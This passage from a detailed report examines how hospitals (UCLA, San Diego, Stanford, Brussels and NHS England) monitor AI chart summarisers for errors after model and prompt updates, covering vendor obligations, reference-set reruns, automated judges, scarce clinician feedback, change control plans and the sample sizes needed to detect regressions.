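Clinicians also used the summaries less over time, interacting with 21.5% of them in the first month and 10.5% by the third. About two-thirds of doctors were still using the tool at least occasionally, so Yesil Science goes too far in concluding that doctors rejected it. Some may have learned to open a summary only for unfamiliar patients, since they don't need one for a patient they saw last week. Others may have stopped because they found mistakes. A hospital that treats falling use as a warning of a bad model update should first find out how fast use falls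 without one.

Unlike the audit, the trial had a control group, so UCLA could separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed during those months. This is no longer possible once every clinician has the tool. But the outcomes UCLA describes are workload, time, burnout, usability, satisfaction, productivity and patients' experience. None of them measures whether the summaries were correct, so the trial could have found the same benefits from a tool that regularly left out stopped drugs. The trial also tested only the version that Epic supplied in early 2026. Hospitals will not run a 90-day trial for every model update, but they can repeat an audit within weeks.

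### What to ask of the vendor

Epic provides some ways to check its AI. At San Diego, physicians had to rate each summary positive or negative in the tool, which sent the ratings to Epic, and 133 of 208 were positive. The hospital learned more from the optional written comments, because physicians sometimes gave a positive rating and then described a fault. Epic also publishes seismometer, open-source software that hospitals can use to check AI models on their own data. This works well for predictive models, since a hospital can compare a sepsis alert with what later happened to the patient. A summary has no such outcome to compare it with, so somebody has to check it against the chart.

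A hospital needs more than this from its vendor, starting with notice of every new version. San Diego knew that its tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which was about 17 months old when the test began, but NYU Langone could not see the exact version of its model. The notice should cover changes to the prompt, the selection of notes, the input limit and the display as well as the model. For example, raising Epic's 24,000-character limit might change the summaries more than a new model would. Heymann describes Ergo, a new Epic interface due in November 2026 that combines several of the company's AI assistants on one screen. Ergo could change how clinicians use a summary even if the summary's text stayed the same.

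Notice also has to come early enough for physicians to rate a new sample of summaries, which a hospital can't arrange in two days.

Logs are just as important. According to the trial registration, the outpatient tool did not store its summaries in the patient's chart. If a doctor renews apixaban because of a wrong summary, an investigator may be unable to see what the doctor read, and generating the summary again may well produce a different one. The vendor should keep the text of each summary, along with its time, the system version, the notes it used and whether anyone opened it. The hospital also needs to be able to export these logs in bulk so that it can draw a random sample for review.

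San Diego's physicians had a test environment with real records, which is a good start. To check an update, a hospital needs both the current and the upcoming version in that environment before clinicians get the new one. It also needs to be able to run a whole reference set several times without a doctor clicking through each chart.

The right to delay an update is probably the hardest to obtain. A vendor with hundreds of customers won't want to maintain an old version for each hospital that has doubts, and the company that supplies the model may retire the model anyway. Delay can also do harm, because the old version may have faults that the new one corrects. Hospitals could more realistically demand a fixed period of overlap between versions, with an exception for urgent safety fixes, than an unlimited veto. If the vendor refuses even that, the hospital should at least be able to switch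 the feature off for a single department when a test there goes badly.

Hospitals could share some of the testing. Kahl and colleagues expect San Diego's findings to apply elsewhere because Epic gave every site the same prompt, and a fault in that prompt would affect them all. A hospital that found such a fault could warn hundreds of others within days of an update, although each would still have to check for faults that depend on its own notes.

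## Monitoring by hospitals that run their own assistant: Stanford and Brussels

A hospital that runs its own assistant already has the logs and test environments that Epic's customers have to ask for, but it also has to do all the monitoring itself. Stanford Medicine and the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels have described how they do this. Stanford built ChatEHR around models that it rents, while Saint-Luc runs an openly available model on its own server. Both assistants answer many kinds of questions about a patient's chart, and summaries make up between a quarter and a third of their use.

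Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat window to all its physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) in September 2025. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

### Fixed tasks and open questions

Shah and colleagues distinguish automations from the chat window. An automation runs a fixed prompt on fixed kinds of data, for instance to screen inpatients for hospice care or to summarise a chart before a clinic visit. In the chat window, clinicians choose the dates and types of data, then ask whatever they like.

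An automation does the same job every day, so staff can collect typical cases, agree on the right answers and test the software against them. This doesn't work for the chat window, where the user writes the prompt and helps to select the notes, so both vary from one request to the next. Stanford sorted three months of requests into 849 medical tasks, too many to build a reference set for each. Its staff instead use the logs to find the most common requests, then estimate how often the answers are wrong. Summaries were the most common, so Stanford tracks unsupported claims in summaries across all departments, which is a form of capability-based monitoring.

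### Two early pilots

Stanford tested two automations between February and October 2024. The first wrote pre-visit summaries for 29 patients of three ear, nose and throat doctors, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. With so few patients, the true share could be between about 47% and 80%. The second drafted shift summaries for nurses from the medications, measurements and other data charted during the shift. Six nurses assessed these drafts, and one in eight was usable.

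The two pilots took place at the same hospital in the same year, so a good result for one kind of summary is weak evidence about another. The nursing drafts needed substantial changes to both the prompt and the data. In both pilots, each task needed its own data retrieval, and clinicians had to help refine the prompt.

### Rerunning a reference set after a model update

The pilots also gave Stanford its first reference sets. Each entry identifies a patient and contains the part of the record to use, the prompt and an answer that clinicians have approved. Stanford now builds such a set for every new automation. When a provider updates or withdraws a model, staff rerun the sets for the automations that use that model, recalculate the scores and choose which model to use next.

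Hospitals often can't keep the old model. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said in a talk shortly after the release of GPT-5 that some of the hospital's older models would lose support within a couple of months. Staff can then use the rerun to help them choose between replacements.

Keyes's example of a reference set had 100 patients, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small one. If the old and new models answer a yes-or-no question differently for ten of those patients, and the new model is right about eight of the ten, the difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.11). The new model would have to be right about nine to meet the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.02).

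Summaries are harder to score than yes-or-no answers because two good summaries of the same chart can differ in almost every sentence. A person or an automated judge has to compare each new summary with the approved answer. The seven automations in routine use at Stanford mostly screen patients or extract data, and Shah and colleagues publish no scores from before and after a model update. Their procedure is sensible, but they haven't yet shown how well reruns work for summaries.

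Canvas Medical, which makes record systems, has published such scores for its AI scribe. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tested seven versions of the scribe on the same 823 cases. For each case, clinicians had written criteria that a good note should meet. Every version wrote ten notes per case, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs.

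The median score stayed at 83% to 84% through three successive changes to the prompts and the software. It rose to 94.7% with the next version, which used newer models. The lower quartile, the score that three-quarters of the notes reach or exceed, rose from 58.5% to 81%. A fixed set of cases can therefore detect the effect of a model update, at least when the effect is this large. The scores still varied widely after the update, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so some notes must have remained poor. At least a quarter of the notes now had full marks, and the company would need harder cases to measure any further improvement in notes like these.

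The computing cost about $3,600 per version, but writing the criteria took 919 hours of clinicians' time. A hospital has to do most of that work only once, which is a strong argument for reusing the criteria.

### Adding clinicians' verdicts to the set

Stanford also has clinicians record whether they agree with an automation's output, and staff add these verdicts to its reference sets as new cases. This keeps the sets closer to current patients and notes than a collection from 2024 would be.

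However, the new cases are not a fair sample. The hospice automation screens about 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients. If clinicians review only the patients it suggests, nobody judges the eligible patients it missed. In Keyes's account of a similar task, the clinician also sees the model's recommendation and its reasons before deciding, which may make agreement more likely. Staff could reduce both problems by asking clinicians to judge some unflagged charts without seeing the model's answer.

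A growing set also makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. If a model scored 90% on last year's 100 cases and its replacement scores 86% on this year's 150, the added cases may simply be harder. Staff need to run both models on the same version of the set while the old model is still available.

### Extracting the same data again

Stanford periodically extracts the data of some reference patients again and compares the result with the stored copy, because a rerun on stored notes can't test the live data feed. If the copy contains the cardiologist's note of 3 March and the new extraction doesn't, either retrieval has failed or someone has changed the record. The comparison needs no clinician until it finds a difference, so a hospital can run it often.

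Shah and colleagues say that this check can detect both retrieval failures and changes in documentation, but how much it detects depends on the dates that staff extract. If the retrieval software misses every cardiology note written since June, an extraction of the patient's data up to March will still match the stored copy. That extraction also can't show any change in how cardiologists have written their notes since June.

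The table shows which changes each check can detect if the stored records and the repeated extraction cover the same past dates.

| What has changed | Rerun on stored records | Repeated extraction | Clinicians' verdicts on current output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model or the prompt | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Retrieval of old notes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Retrieval of new notes only | No | No | Possibly |
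| How clinicians write new notes | No | No | Possibly |

A hospital can close part of this gap by counting the notes that the software retrieves from each department every week. If the count for cardiology falls from 200 to zero, staff will know to check retrieval from that department. To detect changes in how clinicians write, staff need to add recent records to the reference set.

### System integrity, performance and impact

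*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's three types of checks. System integrity checks test whether the software runs, gets its data and delivers its output. Performance checks test whether the output remains accurate as medical practice and the input data change, and impact checks test whether clinicians or patients still benefit. Each system has a monitoring plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

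Stanford monitors system integrity by logging response times, error codes and the number of tokens processed, and it includes the repeated extractions in this category. Its automations had completed more than 7,500 jobs with few system errors. However, a summary that wrongly lists apixaban as a current medication can still arrive on time and without an error code.

Performance monitoring relies mainly on clinicians' verdicts. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions and 77.9% of the suggestions that a surgical patient should also see a hospital physician. According to Keyes, more frequent disagreement may mean that documentation has changed or that the prompt needs adjusting, and the data science team then has to find the cause.

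A higher rate of agreement is not always better. The automation that looks for infections after surgery deliberately flags many patients, and Stanford expects reviewers to confirm only about 10% of the flags. If that share rose to 30%, the software might have become more accurate, or it might have stopped flagging the less obvious infections. At least one automation, which finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, had no performance figure because Stanford introduced it before consistently collecting verdicts.

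Impact monitoring tracks what happens after the assistant produces its output. Of the patients clinicians confirmed as suitable, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice care, and the surgical service saw 50% of its candidates. Stanford can also count how often clinicians open or copy summaries, but this measures use, not accuracy, since clinicians may copy a wrong summary as readily as a correct one.

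### Unsupported claims before and after the rollout

Stanford checked two batches of summaries from the chat window with an automated judge that compares them with the patient record, much as Duke's judge does. The first batch came from July 2025, during a pilot with about 150 users. The second came from a 10% sample of conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025, after the rollout.

| | Pilot | After rollout |
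|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

When staff reviewed errors from the pilot by hand, they mostly found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values or vital signs, and actions attributed to the wrong person. Some summaries also misread the overall plan, for example describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. In *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, Liang, Colston and colleagues analysed clinicians' comments on an inpatient chart summariser from another Stanford pilot. They found that it also had particular trouble with the order of events, a kind of error that can make a stopped drug appear current.

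After the rollout, half of the summaries had two or more unsupported claims each, with an average of about four, so they contained at least 79% of all unsupported claims. Staff could learn more from finding out what those summaries have in common, such as long records or a particular model, than from the overall average.

The fall from 2.49 to 2.33 is too small to show that the summaries improved. Shah and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the share of summaries with no more than one unsupported claim suggests a standard deviation of about 2.6. The standard error of the difference is then

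2.6 × √(1/447 + 1/719) ≈ 0.16,

which is as large as the difference itself. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.47 claims per summary to a rise of 0.15. The increase from 44% to 50% in the last row is slightly stronger evidence, but it is still borderline.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because between July and December ChatEHR gained hundreds of new users, who had different patients and asked for different things. If they wanted shorter summaries, errors per summary would fall without any gain in accuracy. Counting errors per 100 statements would avoid that problem.

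The samples are also too small to detect a modest decline. For Stanford to have an 80% chance of detecting a change, the average would have to shift by about 0.44 claims per summary, or 18%. A model update that made summaries 10% worse would probably go unnoticed.

### What the count leaves out

Like the other automated counts, this one excludes omissions and ignores severity. The judge's prompt included a question about the worst harm each summary could cause, but the paper does not report the answers. Stanford could publish them without any new data, but it would first need to check a sample against physicians' ratings.

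The number of unsupported claims is uncertain. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the summary in passages of 500 characters and compares each with up to 200 similar passages from the record. It gives one verdict per passage and explains it in one or two sentences, and the count is based on the errors in those explanations. The count may be too low, because a short explanation might mention only two of the four errors in a passage. False alarms could also inflate it, as they did at Duke. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with the judge's flags.

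Stanford also rents the language model it uses as a judge. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may keep applying outdated clinical standards unless someone regularly updates or revalidates it.

Another model sorted requests by type, and only those it labelled as summarisation reached the judge, so some summaries were left out. "Summarize this patient's medical history" qualified, but "What is this patient's medical history?" counted as question answering, although the doctor may have wanted the same text. Clinicians agreed with this sorting only 69.5% of the time. One worked example in the sorting prompt gives a discharge summary the category number for text classification, apparently by mistake. Stanford's sample may therefore contain too few discharge summaries.

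### The Brussels assistant

Saint-Luc uses Epic for its records but built its own assistant, which Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. The assistant runs on Qwen3-235B, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

For each question, the software gives the model the patient's allergies, conditions, medications and immunisations, each with its entry date so that the model can identify old information. It then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, with a limit of 50,000 characters. This limit is about twice that of Epic's tool at UCLA, but only around 14% of the text in the median Wisconsin emergency chart. The assistant can also use up to ten recent documents from other providers in Brussels. Clinicians see a list of the documents it used and can open them.

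The hospital first tested the assistant for a month with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, who had 482 conversations with it. They most often asked for summaries, which they did in 142 conversations. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with the assistant between 8 May and 13 October 2025.

During the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. In routine use, the hospital received 190 ratings, on less than 1% of replies. Griot and colleagues think the pilot volunteers gave more feedback because they were unusually keen and knew they were part of a study. A hospital that plans its monitoring around the feedback rate in a pilot will probably get far less feedback than it expects.

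Griot and colleagues also conclude from the ratings that hallucinations and factual mistakes were rare. The ratings can't support this, because physicians gave no feedback on 94% of the replies. They reported one hallucination in the 142 summary conversations, whereas Stanford's rate of 0.73 per summary would have produced about 100. The two hospitals use different models, and some of Stanford's hallucinations may be false alarms, but a gap this wide is probably due more to how each hospital looked for errors.

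### Why complaints cannot serve as the alarm

Feedback is scarce at other hospitals too. At Stanford, about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any in the first three months. This is a share of users, so it isn't comparable with the 5.8% of replies in Brussels. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) gives a better basis for comparison. It doesn't name its assistant, but the authors and setting match ChatEHR. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure for written comments on AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco.

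| System | Outputs | With feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels, pilot | 815 replies | 47 | 5.8% |
| Brussels, routine use | about 20,000 replies | 190 | 0.9% |
| Stanford, September 2025 to April 2026 | 74,729 interactions | 1,196 | 1.6% |
| San Francisco, AI scribes | 50,123 consultations | 467 | 0.9% |

Judging by its figures, Stanford could easily miss a serious fault. Its assistant handles about 2,300 interactions a week, of which roughly 700 would be summaries. Suppose a model update introduces a dangerous error into 1% of these summaries, or seven a week, and clinicians notice half. If they rate 1.6% of the errors they notice, Stanford will receive one complaint about the fault every 18 weeks or so. Even if they are angry enough to rate 10%, it will receive one about every three weeks, along with some 14 negative ratings a week about other problems.

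Clinicians may not report problems for several reasons. Griot and colleagues point out that they are busy, that a rating takes extra clicks and that nothing happens if they skip it. Dai and colleagues add that a doctor may correct an error without reporting it. Clinicians also can't report the errors they don't notice, which are the most dangerous.

The few users who leave feedback are not typical. In San Francisco, 415 of 470 physicians never left a comment, while one left 151, almost a third of the total. A group of comments about missing sleep-medicine details seems to have come from a single specialist. At Stanford, residents use the assistant a lot but rarely rate it, while nurses rate it much more often. If many nurses started using the assistant in the same month as a model update, the number of complaints could rise even if the new model was better.

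A rating also measures user satisfaction, which is different from accuracy. In Brussels, one physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer while commenting that it had misreported an eye operation. Unell and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers users would reject, and it did better when it was given the user's role and department and the language model that would answer. It scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hospitals could use such predictions to decide which answers need extra checks, but the prediction model was trained only on data from people who give ratings.

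Comments are still worth collecting, because they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A physician in Brussels wondered why the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology reports, and staff found that the hospital's data feed had not indexed some pathology results correctly. But staff can't judge from one such comment how many patients a fault affects, or assume that the summaries are fine because few comments arrive in a month. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise concludes that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring on their own.

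Griot and colleagues suggest checking a regular sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. Stanford already does something similar for unsupported claims. A hospital can also ask a small group for feedback directly. In the Stanford pilot that Liang and colleagues describe, 26 clinicians commented on 124 of 783 summaries (16%), about ten times the rate of ratings in routine use.

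### What each hospital controls when the model changes

Saint-Luc runs its model on its own server, so the hospital, not an outside provider, decides when the model changes and can keep the old version for as long as it wants. It also records which version produced each answer, so staff can trace an error to a particular model.

Before an update, staff test the new model on their own standard tasks and on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Physicians known as "champions" then use it with real patients for a fixed period, which is longer for bigger changes, and the hospital adopts or rejects it on their advice. MedQA is of little use for judging summaries, because a model can know a great deal of medicine and still overlook a relevant note in a patient's record. The champions' trial is more realistic but may be too small to reveal uncommon errors. If a new model makes a dangerous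 error in 1% of summaries, there is a 24% chance that no such error will appear in 142 summaries, the number in the pilot month.

This control is expensive. The server cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for research and other work. Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on equipment costing less than $50,000. Stanford was paying about $1,500 a month to run the models behind its chat window in late 2025. A hospital that keeps an old model also forgoes newer ones, which are usually better.

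Stanford controls the prompt, the data and the choice of model, but not how long a model remains available. Unell and colleagues report that the assistant they studied used two models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Stanford therefore has to finish its reruns before the provider retires the old version. Even Saint-Luc depends on others for part of its data, so a change in how the regional network supplies documents could alter its summaries while the model stays the same.

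Neither hospital has published a comparison of summaries before and after a model update. The nearest example is a monthly report that Keyes showed in his talk, which compared the rates of unsupported claims from the three models ChatEHR was using. GPT-4o mini had a much higher rate than the other two, and the team recommended dropping it. Because all three models were in use during the same month, a change in the notes can't explain the difference. ChatEHR chooses a model partly by the length of the record, so the models did not receive the same patients' records. But GPT-4o mini accepts less text than many newer models, so it probably got the shorter records, which should have made its task easier.

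## Replacing the model under a change control plan: the NHS England summarisation test

NHS England compared summaries generated before and after a model update, using only synthetic notes. It wanted to know whether it could replace the model in its summariser, or revise the prompt, without a new regulatory assessment each time. The test was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers try out regulatory ideas under the supervision of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes NHS England's own account of the test.

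### What a change control plan contains

A manufacturer may need a new assessment before making a significant change to a regulated medical device. A change control plan lets it agree some changes in advance. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) lists three parts of such a plan: the changes the manufacturer may make, how it will make them safely, and an assessment of their impact, including the benefits.

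The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) adds that, for each type of change, a plan should state the conditions that allow it, the evidence required before and afterwards, the acceptance limits, the monitoring, and how to track versions and return to the old one. For example, an entry for a summariser might allow a newer model of the same family when the provider is about to withdraw the old one. It might require a comparison on 800 records, limit any rise in serious errors to two percentage points, and require the supplier to keep the old version available for 30 days.

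The idea of a change control plan comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers submit the plan with their application to market a device, so the FDA's guidance applies to AI software that is a medical device and needs FDA authorisation. Draft British rules from 2026 limit formal plans to devices overseen by an Approved Body, an independent organisation that assesses devices for the market. They exclude Class I, the lowest-risk class, whose manufacturers mostly certify their own products. NHS England intends to put its summariser in Class I, so under the draft rules it could not formally use the kind of plan it tested, though any hospital can still use the method.

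### The summariser and its synthetic patients

NHS England's tool, Safe Summarisation, condenses the notes from a hospital stay into four sections: what the patient reported, what staff observed, their assessment and the plan. A language model first copies relevant quotes from the notes, and further calls to the model turn the quotes into a summary. Software checks that the quotes match the notes word for word. The clinician sees the summary beside the notes, with a list of points to check, and can accept each section, edit it or write a new one. This software check should prevent invented quotes, but it can't prevent omissions, because a fact the model doesn't quote never reaches the summary.

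Clinicians reviewed the synthetic notes in two rounds and a workshop. They found that early versions were too wordy, used unrealistic abbreviations and lacked some types of note, and the team corrected these faults. The team expected nearly all inputs to be under 10,000 tokens, about a tenth of the length of the median Wisconsin emergency chart. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well models summarise long records in which old notes contradict new ones.

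Another Airlock participant, the company TORTUS, found that results on synthetic data can be too favourable. It tested a filter that removes hallucinations from its AI scribe's notes. On synthetic consultations, the filter cut the share of passages that went beyond the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3%. On real consultations, the share fell only from 2.9% to 1.3%.

### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.6

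The main test replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before running it, the team compared the two models' designs and rated most differences as low-risk, partly because both models belong to the same family. One exception was that the newer model refuses fewer requests. It might therefore quote passages about overdoses or self-harm that the older one had left out, so the team recommended testing it on notes with such content. The team also recommended keeping the model's reasoning effort constant, so that a change in this setting would not be confused with a change of model.

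The team then compared summaries of two weeks of notes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted as the automated judge and scored them on five measures.

| Measure | What the judge looked for | What the team required | Result with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Sentences with direct support in the notes | Significant improvement | No significant change |
| Completeness | Coverage of the points a good summary needs | Significant improvement | Improved |
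| Conciseness | Little repetition or padding | Not significantly worse | Improved |
| Readability | Text that is easy to follow | Not significantly worse | Worse |
| Toxicity | Insults, threats and similar language | Not significantly worse | No significant change |

The new model therefore missed two of the requirements. According to the MHRA, NHS England's framework blocks a change that does not meet its thresholds, so the team should have stopped this one or justified different thresholds. The case study treats the fall in readability as a sign that the monitoring works, and concludes that some model swaps may be manageable under a change control plan. It does not say whether this swap would have gone ahead, or give results from the clinical review that was among the criteria.

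The requirements may have been at fault rather than the model. When the team summarised one set of notes 500 times, groundedness was always 1.0, the highest possible score. If the other notes scored nearly as high, no model could have improved the scores significantly. The readability judge rated summaries for a reader without medical training and marked down jargon, although the tool's main users include clinicians. The team also found that the new model packed more information into its summaries, which some doctors might prefer. A hospital should first test its acceptance limits on the existing version to find out whether a good replacement could meet them.

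The choice of judge is harder to defend. Nobody had calibrated the judge against clinicians, and it was the same model as the outgoing summariser, so it may have scored its own style too highly or missed the kinds of errors it makes itself. Its completeness scores also varied widely across the 500 runs, even though the notes were identical.

The team concluded that it needed a better measure of completeness. It worked with clinicians to write 49 questions that a good summary should answer, such as which medications changed during the stay and why. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and software scores how similar the answers are. A score above 0.7 counts as a strong match, and answers scoring below 0.4 go to a human for review. If only the notes contain an answer, the score is zero. This is a sensible way to find omissions, but similarity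 scores can be high for sentences that differ in one crucial word, so "on apixaban" and "off apixaban" might count as a match.

### Small prompt changes and an unknown disease

In a separate test, the team added a few sentences to the start of the prompt to give the model a role. Summaries were more complete when the role was a senior consultant, and more readable when it was an administrative assistant with no medical training. The team had also expected the consultant role to make summaries more concise, but that improvement was not significant. A prompt edit that looks cosmetic can therefore change what a summary contains. NHS England's rule is to change only one kind of instruction at a time, such as the task description or the safety restrictions, so that staff can tell which edit caused an effect.

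The effect of a prompt edit also depends on the model. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, revised a prompt to reduce omissions in notes written from recorded ward rounds. Omissions fell from 31.6% to 28.7% of the key facts with one model but rose from 24.1% to 40.4% with another. They tested only one simulated case, so part of the difference may be chance. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) found that the same prompt change affected factual faithfulness in some models but not in others. A hospital that replaces its model should therefore test the new model with the prompt it will use, and test again if it rewrites the prompt.

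NHS England also tried to make the summariser fail by introducing an invented disease halfway through a four-week period. The scores did not change, probably because the model could infer what it needed from the surrounding text. Completeness fell only after the team removed symptoms and other details from the notes of patients with the disease. The team suspects the judge was also part of the problem, since it had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. The team recommends watching the input data for unexpected content and collecting user feedback quickly, instead of relying on the judge alone.

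### Which changes need fresh approval

NHS England thought its change control plan could cover prompt edits, additional reference material and a switch to another model from the same family, if each change passed its tests. It considered a switch to another provider's model riskier, and its rating scheme calls for revalidation before use when the new model behaves materially differently.

Experts at a workshop on 11 February 2026 were stricter. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, they thought a plan could probably cover prompt refinements, but that switching to a different model version would fall outside it in most cases. They agreed that a change of intended purpose or a higher risk class needs reassessment. They also considered a shift from professional to lay users significant, which matters to NHS England because it hopes to eventually produce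 summaries for patients. Neither the workshop's conclusions nor the case study is official MHRA policy.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, estimates that models are withdrawn and replaced roughly every 12 months. If every new version needed fresh approval, a manufacturer might have to seek it every year just to keep its summariser running.

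The prompt test is also a reason not to base approval on the type of change alone, since a few sentences in the prompt had a measurable effect. The MHRA similarly says that the risk may change greatly if a clinician no longer has to confirm an AI's output, even though the model stays the same. It would make more sense to base approval on how the change affects errors and how clinicians use the summary. The manufacturer would then need evidence that its tests can detect a dangerous change.

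### A newer model can make different errors

Newer models are usually better on average, but an upgrade can reduce one kind of error and increase another. After revising their prompt, Verma and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same five simulated intensive care cases. An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Those models are now outdated, but the study separated the three kinds of error.

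| Comparison | Error | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7, share of key facts | Omission | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| | Addition without support | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| | Partly wrong or incomplete | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, share of summaries with the error | Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| | Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| | Omission | 50% | 47% |

The newer Claude model left out far fewer facts but added about three times as many that the transcript did not support. The fall in omissions was statistically significant, but with only five cases, the increase in unsupported additions was not. GPT-4 made fewer errors of all three kinds, though it improved much less on omissions than on inaccuracies. A hospital that tracked only omissions would have missed most of the improvement from the GPT upgrade and the possible increase in unsupported additions from Claude.

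Research outside medicine suggests that replacing a model normally makes some outputs better and others worse. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined replacements of commercial models on several benchmarks. In all nine combinations of replacement and benchmark, some test items reliably improved while others reliably got worse. In earlier work it cites on open-weight models, a single run missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model's answers, that would identify the items that get worse, but no single sign worked across all the tasks. A hospital therefore can't predict which patients will get worse summaries, and has to include the records it is most worried about in the test.

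### How many summaries a comparison needs

Suppose the current version makes a serious error in 2% of summaries, and a hospital wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). If it checks a separate random sample for each version, the number of summaries per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

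The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in brackets measures the random variation in the two error rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference the hospital wants to detect. The two versions together need 2,280 summaries. Clinicians would need 418 hours to review them at about 11 minutes each, which is slightly longer than a PDSQI-9 rating takes.

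The hospital can reduce this random variation by running both versions on the same records. Only records where exactly one version makes a serious error count towards the comparison, because the others show no difference between the versions. The more errors the versions share, the less random variation remains. In the table, the old version's error rate is again 2% and the new version's is 4%.

| Share of the old version's errors that the new version repeats | Records needed | Rating time for both summaries |
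|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 1,140 | about 420 hours |
| Half | 780 | about 290 hours |
| All | 390 | about 140 hours |

Reviewers also save time because they read each record only once to check both summaries. But the number of records needed falls by less if the summariser's output varies from run to run, as Epic's did, because even an unchanged version may not make the same errors twice.

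Choosing difficult records can reduce the number of summaries needed even further. If the old version makes serious errors in 10% of records with a recently stopped drug, the hospital can detect a rise to 20% with about 200 summaries per version, even if each version is tested on different records. The result applies only to records like these, but errors in them may be the most dangerous.

NHS England used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is not suited to rare errors. For each possible score, the test compares the share of old and new summaries at or below it, then takes the largest gap. With *n* summaries per version, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) to be significant. If serious errors rise from 2% to 4%, the gap is only 0.02, and reaching significance would take about 9,200 summaries per version. The test also treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, even though both models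 summarised the same notes. It is better at detecting a shift that affects most summaries, such as the fall in readability.

### How much worse a new version may be

The requirement that no measure be significantly worse is also too easy to meet when the test is small. Suppose reviewers find four serious errors in 200 old summaries and six in 200 new ones. The difference of one percentage point is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about two points better to four points worse, so the new version could have three times the old error rate.

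A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The hospital first sets a margin, the largest increase in errors it would accept. It approves the new version only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below that margin. In this example, the new version would fail with a margin of two points, because an increase of four points is still plausible.

A stricter margin requires more summaries. If both versions have a true error rate of 2%, the hospital needs about 770 summaries per version for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of two percentage points, and about 3,080 with a margin of one. These figures are for separate samples, and using the same records for both versions can again reduce them. A hospital should set the margin on clinical grounds before it sees the results, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose one that the new version happens to meet.

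Serious errors need a separate limit, because an average can hide them. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to write notes on 250 consultations. Average factual accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, but critical hallucinations rose from one to 13. A hospital that allowed average accuracy to fall by one percentage point could have approved the replacement.

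NHS England's case study argues for counting critical errors per document and for reporting the assessment and plan sections separately, because an earlier study found that errors were concentrated in those sections. In that earlier study, 44% of fabrications were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But the NHS England team did not test error severity or bias, and it scored the summary as a whole, so its results cannot show whether the upgrade made dangerous errors more or less common.

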